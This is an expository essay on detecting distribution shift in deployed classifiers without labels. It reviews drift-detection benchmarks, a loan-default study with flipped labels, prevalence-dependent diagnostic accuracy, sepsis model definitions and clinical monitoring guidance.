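Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution behind a stream of data. In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) reviewed 61 publications on detecting it without labels. They found ten algorithms that met their criteria and tested seven of them on eleven real data streams, including weather records, electricity data and poker hands.

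Only one stream had both known drift times and stable periods between them. It contains 52,848 measurements of insects' wing beats, taken in a trap, and the task is to identify the kind of insect. Temperature affects how fast an insect beats its wings, so the measurements were ordered by temperature to produce five abrupt changes. These shifts change the class-conditional distributions in ways that show up in the inputs.

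| Detector | How it looks for change | Drifts missed, of 5 | Average delay | Average gap between false alarms | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new | 3 | 92 | 20,664 | 104.6 |
| BNDM | Tests each feature separately | 0 | 146 | 4,927 | 33.7 |
| SPLL | Fits a density to old inputs and scores new ones | 1 | 133 | 5,185 | 31.2 |
| CSDDM | Compares old and new inputs within clusters | 0 | 220 | 2,328 | 10.6 |
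| OCDD | Counts outliers | 1 | 340 | 3,348 | 7.9 |
| IBDD | Measures squared differences between old and new inputs | 2 | 211 | 2,451 | 7.0 |
| UDetect | Tracks standard deviations | 1 | 248 | 1,446 | 4.7 |

Delays and the gaps between false alarms are counted in measurements. The combined score is the gap divided by the delay, multiplied by the share of drifts detected. D3 has by far the best score, even though it missed three of the five drifts, because it so rarely raised a false alarm.

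A low number of missed drifts is also weak evidence, because any alarm before the next drift counts as a detection and the drifts are about 8,800 measurements apart on average. A detector that raised alarms at random every 1,446 measurements would miss almost no drifts, but its average delay would be about 1,446 measurements. UDetect's delay of 248 measurements shows that it was reacting to the changes.

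The table shows each detector at its best settings, which Lukats and colleagues identified using the known drift times. An operator without that information would probably do worse.

For the other ten streams, they scored a detector by the accuracy of a classifier that starts over after each alarm and learns from the true labels. This tends to reward frequent alarms, whether or not anything has changed. In one stream of outdoor objects, consecutive items usually belong to the same class, so repeating the previous label is right about 90% of the time. The best classifier paired with a detector reached 81% accuracy.

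The benchmark has no results for a change in the labels alone. Lukats and colleagues state that their detectors cannot find such a change because they receive only the inputs. They also note that most artificial data streams in standard software create drift by changing the rule that assigns labels while leaving the features unchanged. They judged these streams unsuitable and built two new ones, each with 30 drifts, in which the features change as well. At the reported settings, five of the seven detectors found every drift on one stream, and six found every drift on the other.

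Leaving out the standard streams makes sense for comparing detectors, since all of them would fail on those streams, but the detection rates therefore apply only to shifts that change the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites the benchmark as confirming that label-free detectors miss shifts that leave the inputs unchanged, although the benchmark gives only the theoretical argument for this.

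### Flipped labels in loan records

That paper, by Oleg Solozobov, does include a change in the labels alone. It uses 1,370,742 loans that the American company Lending Club made from 2008 to 2018. A logistic regression trained on the 2008 loans predicts which borrowers will default. Four monitors compare each later year with 2008, using the borrowers' features, the predicted scores, and the uncertainty and confidence of the predictions.

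Solozobov ran the monitors on the original data and on three altered versions:

- **Noisy features.** Random noise distorts income, the ratio of debt to income, and the use of revolving credit.
- **Noisy features and flipped labels.** The noise has the same strength, and 2% to 20% of loans also have their outcome reversed.
- **Flipped labels only.** The features stay the same, and 3% to 25% of loans have their outcome reversed.

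The first two altered versions gave identical readings on every monitor in every year. Flipping only the labels gave the same readings as the original data, even though it raises the 2013 default rate from 16% to 33% if the flipped loans are a random sample.

This result follows from the design, because the monitors use the features and the predictions of a fixed model, and reversing an outcome in a separate column changes neither. The differences are exactly zero because both runs use the same loans. Two separate samples from the same population would differ slightly by chance.

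Solozobov accurately describes the test as a structural verification. A nonzero difference would have revealed a programming error that let the monitors see the labels, not an ability to detect such changes without labels. The zero is therefore not new evidence that label-free monitors can't detect them, and neither is the same zero in a companion study of online payment fraud.

The unaltered loans are more informative, because their inputs changed a great deal. One of the monitors uses the population stability index, a standard measure of how far a feature's distribution has moved. It sorts values into bins and computes

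PSI = Σ_b (q_b − p_b) ln(q_b / p_b),

where p_b and q_b are the old and new shares in bin b. Default rates in the data range from 13% to 27%. Under label shift, the ratio q_b/p_b always lies between the ratios of the new to the old class priors. Even a move across that whole range of default rates could therefore raise the index of a single feature to at most about 0.13, or 0.76 if we add up all six monitored features. From 2010 on, the reported feature index was never below 1.0.

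The label shift assumption clearly failed in these data. The failure produced a signal that a monitor could detect, but that signal does not show whether the predictions got worse. The combined alert reached its maximum in 2012 and stayed there, without any artificial changes.

### Alarms based on disagreement between classifiers

A more useful monitor would raise an alarm only when accuracy has dropped. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose one called D3M (unrelated to D3). It relies on the idea that several classifiers can fit the source data about equally well but disagree on unfamiliar inputs. It works as follows:

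1. Train a neural network whose last layer represents a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single output.
2. Draw a batch of source inputs that the training did not use. Sample many sets of predictions from the network, and record the highest share of the batch on which any set disagrees with the network's main predictions.
3. Repeat this for many batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
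4. Compute the same number for a batch of target inputs, and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the source values.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from different hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table gives the share of batches of 50 that triggered an alarm at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

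| Method | Heart patients | New photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the classifier's predictions | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier trained to tell source from target | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

Detectron did as well or better on two of the three, but it needs the training data and further training after deployment, while D3M needs neither. D3M's results on the heart patients varied between runs with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

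The results on the new photographs show that whether a shift is detected depends on what a method measures. Two of the methods raised alarms about as often as they would by chance, while the disagreement methods detected the shift in most of the batches.

Another experiment used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed nearly the same in later half-years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was tested on data with growing shares of patients outside that age range, its performance fell and D3M detected the change.

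The theoretical guarantees apply to an idealized version of D3M with two classes. Nguyen and colleagues replace the loss of accuracy, which the monitor cannot measure, with the condition that some classifier about as accurate on the source as the deployed one disagrees with it more often on the target than on the source. When this condition does not hold, false alarms stay close to the chosen rate. When it does, D3M detects it with enough data, provided that the highest possible disagreement is also greater on the target than on the source; otherwise, more data does not help.

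The link between disagreement and accuracy depends on the assumption that the same rule labels source and target inputs and gives each input a single certain label. This assumption excludes every undetectable conditional shift. Under this rule, the two classes occupy separate regions of the input space. If the target inputs are a mixture of the source classes, the target inputs in each region must have the same distribution as the source class in that region, so label shift holds.

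Without the assumption, the guarantee does not extend to accuracy. In the earlier example, the three-score classifier's accuracy fell from 84% to 68% while the distribution of its scores stayed the same, so D3M would raise alarms only at its false-alarm rate.

Even with the assumption, the link to accuracy holds in only one direction. If accuracy falls, the true labeling rule is a classifier that disagrees more often with the deployed one. To infer a fall in accuracy from a rise in disagreement, Nguyen and colleagues require the rise to be at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between source and target inputs and ε is the source error. But disagreement is the probability of a set of inputs, so it cannot rise by more than κ. Their condition therefore never holds when the inputs have changed.

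The earlier blood-test example, where any cutoff in the gap between 48 and 52 fits the source labels, shows how an alarm can be wrong. If the deployed cutoff is 48 and this is also the true cutoff, the classifier makes no errors in either population. A cutoff of 52 also fits the source labels but classifies every target patient in the gap differently. An alarm would mean only that the source data cannot show whether the classifier is right about these patients.

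### Changing class frequencies and class-conditional distributions together

The experiments so far test alarms. *RLSbench* instead tests whether methods that assume label shift still help when the assumption is false. It studies what Garg and colleagues call relaxed label shift, where the class priors may change freely but each class-conditional distribution may change only a little:

max_y D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ ε,

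where D is some distance between distributions and ε is small. They acknowledge that it is hard to verify in practice that ε is small.

The researchers began with 56 source-target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. The class-conditional distributions already differed within these pairs, for example because the images came from different hospitals or were drawings instead of photographs. The class frequencies differed little, so the researchers used the target labels to resample the target data, changing these frequencies by varying amounts, and then hid the labels. This produced 560 pairs, on which they trained more than 30,000 models using 13 methods.

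When class frequencies changed severely, most popular adaptation methods did worse than a classifier trained only on source data. Two corrections helped. One balances the classes during training, using predicted labels for the target data. The other estimates the target class frequencies with methods designed for label shift and adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match. Together they often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large changes in class frequencies, and they changed accuracy by less than half a point when the frequencies stayed the same. No method was best on every dataset.

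A correction can help even when its assumption is false, because the error in the estimated frequencies depends on how much the classes have changed. Suppose the change has the mixing form Tq = π described earlier, and at most 5% of the members of any class have come to resemble another class. The estimator returns Tq instead of q, so no class's estimated share is off by more than 5 percentage points, even though the change is undetectable. In world B, where a third of ill people score like healthy people, the error is 20 points.

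The gains therefore suggest that many of the changes in the benchmark did limited damage to the estimates. A clinic cannot infer from them whether its own change is equally mild. Garg and colleagues note that how well the estimators work depends on how the class-conditional distributions change, and they advise taking performance on any benchmark "with a grain of salt".

Some later work has used more artificial shifts. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) adopts the same definition but reports doubts, based on visual inspection, that ε is small between CIFAR-10 and its newly collected version. Its experiments instead use test images altered in a controlled way. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk likewise control how much the class probabilities change within subgroups. Such experiments show how the size of a violation affects a method, but they reveal less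 about which violations occur naturally.

### Do the benchmark results generalize?

Label-free methods often do well in these experiments. For example, average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy with small errors on new versions of ImageNet. This may be because natural shifts usually change the input distribution detectably, or because researchers mostly test shifts that do.

The loan data support the idea that natural shifts are visible in unlabeled features, since the feature distribution changed far more than label shift allows. A change in patients or equipment is also unlikely to make the distribution of rich inputs an exact mixture of the source classes, and in simulations, Vaz and colleagues' consistency test lost its power only at or near such a mixture.

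There is more direct evidence that the tests favor drifts that change the inputs. Lukats and colleagues excluded artificial streams in which only the labels change. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores between 0.80 and 1.00 for its detectors, where 1 means no missed drifts and no false alarms. But the drift in its tests comes from new classes, such as radio signals from locations absent from the training data, which change the inputs. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, the simulated drifts alter the mean, variance or covariance of the features. Han and colleagues found that prediction sets failed after a change of motion sensor, which probably changed the recordings too.

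Researchers who build benchmarks from ordinary datasets may unintentionally exclude an important kind of shift, in which the definition of a class changes, as it does when doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria. They usually want labels to mean the same thing in the source and target, so they avoid such data.

The two explanations are compatible, because a single shift can include some changes that unlabeled data can reveal and others that it cannot. In the loan data with flipped labels, the monitors would have raised alarms every year, but only because the features changed. A benchmark that counts any alarm as a success would give the monitors a perfect score.

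The benchmark results are therefore good evidence about new equipment and populations, at least when the monitor receives the full inputs. They are much weaker evidence about milder cases of a disease, and almost no evidence about changed definitions.

To find out how common undetectable shifts are, researchers would need to sample deployments instead of choosing shifts. They could enroll a large set of deployed classifiers before anyone knows whether their populations have changed, and fix the consistency test and its settings in advance. In each period, they would label a random sample of inputs, regardless of what the classifier predicted or whether the test raised an alarm. With 100 labels, they could estimate an accuracy of 68% to within about 9 percentage points. Testing for changes within classes would often take more labels. Some inputs would need two labels, one under the old class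 definitions and one under the current ones.

The most important measurement is the share of conditional shifts, identified using labels, that the consistency test misses. If the test missed none of 60 independent shifts, the researchers could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of such shifts. If it missed many, they could repeat it with more unlabeled inputs to distinguish near-mixtures from exact mixtures.

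A cheaper version could use old records from many lenders, because most loan records eventually show whether the borrower defaulted. Researchers could freeze a model at each starting date, run the test on later applicants, and only then look at the real outcomes, without flipping any labels. This would cover only approved loans, and the results for credit might not hold for medicine.

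## Evidence from diagnostic tests and deployed classifiers

A prospective study of that kind would take years, but medicine already has similar data. Doctors have measured the accuracy of the same diagnostic tests in thousands of populations with different prevalences, using a reference standard for the labels. They commonly assume that a test has the same sensitivity and specificity in all of these populations, which would be true if label shift held between them.

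### Accuracy varies with prevalence

Across 6,909 accuracy studies from 552 meta-analyses, sensitivity tends to rise with prevalence and specificity tends to fall. The table sorts the studies in each meta-analysis into four groups by prevalence. Its last two columns apply the odds ratios to a hypothetical test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest-prevalence group.

| Prevalence | Odds of detecting an ill person, relative to lowest group | Odds of clearing a healthy person, relative to lowest group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
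|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 | 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Second | 1.17 | 0.74 | 82% | 87% |
| Third | 1.32 | 0.65 | 84% | 85% |
| Highest quarter | 1.47 | 0.47 | 85% | 81% |

Both changes raise the share of people who test positive, so an estimator that assumes label shift overestimates the rise in prevalence. Suppose a clinic measures the test's error rates in the population from the first row, then uses the test in the population from the last row, where 40% of people are ill. About 46% test positive, and the estimator gives a prevalence of (0.46 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 51%.

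Individual tests differ greatly from this average. Prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity or specificity in only eight of an earlier set of 23 meta-analyses, which covered 416 studies. Between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points.

One of the eight concerned CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, the estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and the specificity fell from 97% to 58%. If a hospital used the sensitivity and specificity from 25% prevalence in a population with 82% prevalence, it would find 88% of scans positive and compute an impossible prevalence of 129%. After a smaller change, the result could be wrong but still plausible. At a prevalence of 40%, interpolating on the log-odds scale gives a sensitivity of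 about 83% and a specificity of about 93%, and the hospital would compute a prevalence of 52%.

### Why the two change together

Adding more ill people to a population does not by itself change how a test works on each of them, so if accuracy changes with prevalence, something else must affect both. Disease severity is an obvious candidate. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* defines disease by a cutoff on a continuous trait, as with blood sugar in diabetes. When the whole population moves toward the cutoff, more people cross it, the ill become more severely ill on average, and the healthy come closer to being ill. In one of the paper's scenarios, sensitivity and specificity vary by 30% and likelihood ratios change tenfold.

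A numerical example can show whether a consistency test would detect the change. Suppose the trait follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the top 20% of people count as ill. A test measures the trait with random error, also with standard deviation 1, and any result above 1 is positive. Then everyone's trait rises by 0.59, which doubles the prevalence from 20% to 40%.

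| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 68% |
| Specificity | 86% | 81% |
| Prevalence according to the estimator | 20% | 49% |

The new results are almost a mixture of the old classes. Their cumulative distribution differs from that of the best-fitting mixture by at most about 0.017. By the rough rule used earlier for near-mixtures, a consistency test would need about 6,000 patients to detect the difference. Unlike the mixing construction, this example doesn't require mild cases to score exactly like healthy people.

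An imperfect reference standard can produce the same pattern even when only the prevalence changes. Suppose a test is right for 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people at every prevalence. The reference standard detects 90% of ill people but also labels 5% of healthy people as ill, and its errors are unrelated to the test's. At a prevalence of 10%, a third of the people it labels as ill are healthy, so the test's sensitivity appears to be only 63%. At a prevalence of 50%, the apparent sensitivity rises to 86%, while the apparent specificity falls from 89% to 82%.

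If we define the classes by the reference standard's labels, this is an undetectable conditional shift, and it does not depend on a coincidence. The inputs fit a mixture of the two recorded classes as long as the true prevalence stays between about 1% and 67%. If a clinic measured its error rates at a prevalence of 10% and the prevalence is now 50%, it would estimate that the reference standard would label 75% of its patients as ill, but the actual figure would be 47.5%.

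Referral changes which patients take a test. General practitioners see patients when symptoms first appear, while specialists see patients whom another doctor already suspects of having the disease. After referral, patients with the disease should therefore be at a more advanced stage, and patients without it should resemble them more closely. This should make the test's sensitivity higher and its specificity lower.

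*Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests before and after referral, using 156 studies from nine systematic reviews. None of the tests followed the expected pattern. Seven had higher sensitivity and lower specificity before referral than after, two were higher on both measures, and four were lower on both. A rapid influenza test was 21 percentage points more sensitive before referral, while ultrasound for sinusitis was 22 points less sensitive.

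Vijfschagt and colleagues suggest that general practitioners may read ambiguous symptoms as positive because missing a cancer would be serious. For most of the signs and symptoms they studied, the confidence intervals before and after referral overlapped, so the individual differences are uncertain. But because the differences have no common direction, a monitor can't apply a standard correction when a test moves from hospitals to general practice. The differences also violate the Hui–Walter method's assumption of equal error rates.

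A change in sensitivity proves that a conditional shift has occurred, at least for the classes as recorded, but not that the shift was undetectable without labels. Accuracy studies typically publish counts of true and false positives and true and false negatives. Without labels, these reduce to the share of people who test positive, which is nearly always consistent with the old sensitivity and specificity at some prevalence. In the pulmonary embolism example, researchers might have been able to tell from the scans themselves that the patients had changed, even where the share of positive scans did not reveal it. Checking this would require the full input distribution in both populations, which few studies publish.

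### A sepsis model under three definitions

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, illustrate the effect of changing diagnostic criteria. They evaluated a widely used model from the medical-records company Epic on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and was trained locally using a definition called Sepsis-3. They compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis.

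| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It depends only on the distribution of scores within each class, so label shift cannot change it. Moving from Sepsis-3 to the Adult Sepsis Event definition would therefore be a conditional shift, and it would be undetectable because the inputs would stay the same. An estimator calibrated to Sepsis-3 would still estimate a prevalence of 2.9% after the switch, although the prevalence under the new definition is 2.0%.

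A higher AUROC also does not guarantee fewer false alarms for a hospital. The model's AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but its average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) is lower under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, at 0.16 versus 0.24. SEP-1 counts fewer patients as having sepsis, so a larger share of the alerts are false.

The model ran in the background during the study, so clinicians did not see its scores, and the hospitals did not switch definitions. The comparison therefore shows the effect a switch would have but doesn't measure how often hospitals switch. Hospitals do have a reason to consider adopting the Adult Sepsis Event definition, since it is the basis for a proposed national measure of hospital mortality.

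### A risk score for American veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model called Care Assessment Needs to identify patients at risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. It covers more than five million veterans a year. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the model's original coefficients to each year's patients and compared the predictions with the actual outcomes.

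| | Scores from December 2016 | Scores from December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who went to hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Mean predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Share of patients flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those outcomes that the model flagged | 48% | 48% |
| Share of flagged patients who had the outcome | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The model ranks patients and flags the top tenth, so the flagged share can't change. The black-box estimator, applied to these flags, would return the same prevalence every year. The mean predicted risk would not have helped much either, because pure label shift would have lowered it only from 3.7% to about 3.6% if the 2016 predictions were well calibrated.

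The inputs changed much more, and Kolla and colleagues found pronounced shifts in 19 variables, including outpatient visits, telehealth use, hospital admissions and laboratory results. Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, told HMP Global Learning Network that patients had fewer laboratory tests during the COVID-19 pandemic and that less acutely ill patients stayed home.

These shifts are too large for label shift to explain. Kolla and colleagues treat a change of 0.1 standard deviations as large, but the outcome became only 0.8 percentage points rarer. For label shift to move a variable by 0.1 standard deviations, the variable's averages among patients with and without the outcome would have to differ by more than 12 standard deviations. A consistency test on all the inputs would very probably have rejected label shift.

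Even so, lower prevalence is a simpler explanation for the fall in precision. If the model had flagged the same share of outcomes as in 2016, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced precision from 18.3% to 14.4%, almost exactly the observed figure. Kolla and colleagues also found that retraining the model without the shifted variables did not reduce the decline. An alarm based on the inputs would have correctly signaled a change in the patients, but that change was not the main reason more flags were wrong.

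The fall in prevalence was also hard to foresee. It already showed in the outcomes for the December 2019 scores, which ran to March 2020. Prevalence was 3.1%, down from 3.9% a year earlier, while the mean predicted risk stayed at 3.9%. If the cause was an event after December, such as the start of the pandemic, no check of December's inputs could have found it.

### Four systems with missing and late data

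In the veterans' data, the model's ability to find high-risk patients hardly changed. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four other clinical models for 18 to 24 months and found that some did get worse at ranking patients, although their developers had not altered them.

| Model | Range of outcome prevalence | AUROC at validation | AUROC after six months of use |
|---|---|---|---|
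| Transfer to intensive care | 8.7–9.1% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 6.4–7.0% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 14.2–14.8% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 11.5–12.0% | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Because label shift can't lower AUROC, these declines point to changes within the classes. Chance might explain the small decline in the outpatient model, but probably not the other three. Calibration worsened earlier than AUROC. In the sepsis model, the calibration slope (1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious) fell from 0.99 to 0.86 in the first six months, while AUROC fell by only 0.01.

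Labs and nursing staff increasingly entered vital signs and test results too late for the models to use. In Kopanitsa's regressions, missing and late data explained an additional 21 to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5 to 7% for changes in the patient population. This association doesn't prove that missing and late data affected calibration, but a causal link is plausible because a model without a recent blood pressure reading has less information to predict from.

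Missing data are also easy to monitor, because they are visible in the inputs and label shift often can't explain a change in how frequently they occur. For example, if a test result used to be missing for 5% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, it must be missing for between 5% and 10% of patients in any mixture of the two classes. If it is now missing for 20%, the label shift assumption has failed. A hospital can see this at once, whereas the sepsis labels in Kopanitsa's study took 3 to 14 days to arrive and the outpatient diagnoses took two to eight weeks. A hospital that monitored only the model's scores might still interpret the change as a new prevalence.

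Other field data also suggest that changes in equipment and workflow tend to be detectable without labels. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. A monitor that used no labels detected shifts linked to demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests. Updating the model when the monitor raised an alarm improved the model's performance during the pandemic.

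A change in a classifier's error rates can mislead an estimator even when it visibly alters the unlabeled data. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports that commercial software for detecting bleeding in the brain was about 8 percentage points less sensitive and about 3% less specific in real clinical use than in controlled studies. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, these drops add more than three false alarms for every additional missed bleed, so the software flags more scans overall. A hospital that relied on the error rates from the controlled studies would therefore overestimate the number of bleeds, even though its software was missing more of them.

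### What monitoring guidance asks for

Regulators mostly ask about performance, which inputs alone cannot establish. According to Dolin and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines on medical software emphasize prospective, statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. But Kopanitsa argues that existing frameworks give little guidance on how to detect a decline in performance during routine use, especially when labels arrive late or using the model affects them.

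Dolin and colleagues propose to fill this gap with formal hypothesis tests. Some compare the data before and after deployment. Others use labels to test whether performance M has fallen by more than an acceptable margin τ, with the null hypothesis

M_before − M_after ≤ τ.

They also suggest testing whether the joint distribution of the inputs and the correctness of each prediction has changed. This could reveal that the model has become less accurate for a group of patients even if its average accuracy has not fallen. With enough labels, these tests can detect a loss of accuracy whatever kind of shift caused it.

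Dolin and colleagues' proposal is weaker at explaining why the data changed. They first use labels to test for a change in class frequencies, assuming that the class-conditional distributions are unchanged. If the relationship between inputs and labels may also have changed, they recommend using labels to compare the inputs within each class. They add that applying the black-box estimator to unlabeled data can give "qualitative insight" into how much each kind of change contributes.

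The estimator cannot do this reliably. In the three-score example, its prevalence estimate doubles in world C, where only healthy people's scores changed, and it stays the same when prevalence really doubles but the score distribution does not change. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have "their own assumptions and limitations", and they avoid the problem by using labeled data to make comparisons within each class.

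Even a small random sample of labels would help. In world C, 100 labels would give a prevalence estimate of about 20%, give or take 8 percentage points, which is incompatible with the estimator's 40%. This disagreement would show that the label shift assumption had failed, although agreement between the two estimates would not be enough to confirm the assumption.

A check on labeled data can also miss a change if the labels are old. *AEGIS* is a scheme for governing adaptive medical AI under US and EU rules. In a demonstration with a sepsis model, it rejects an update if sensitivity falls below 65% on a fixed set of 4,067 labeled patients, and it raises an alarm if a drift score for the inputs reaches 0.90. If doctors adopted a new definition of sepsis, neither the sensitivity nor the drift score would change, because the inputs would be the same and the fixed set would still have its old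 labels.
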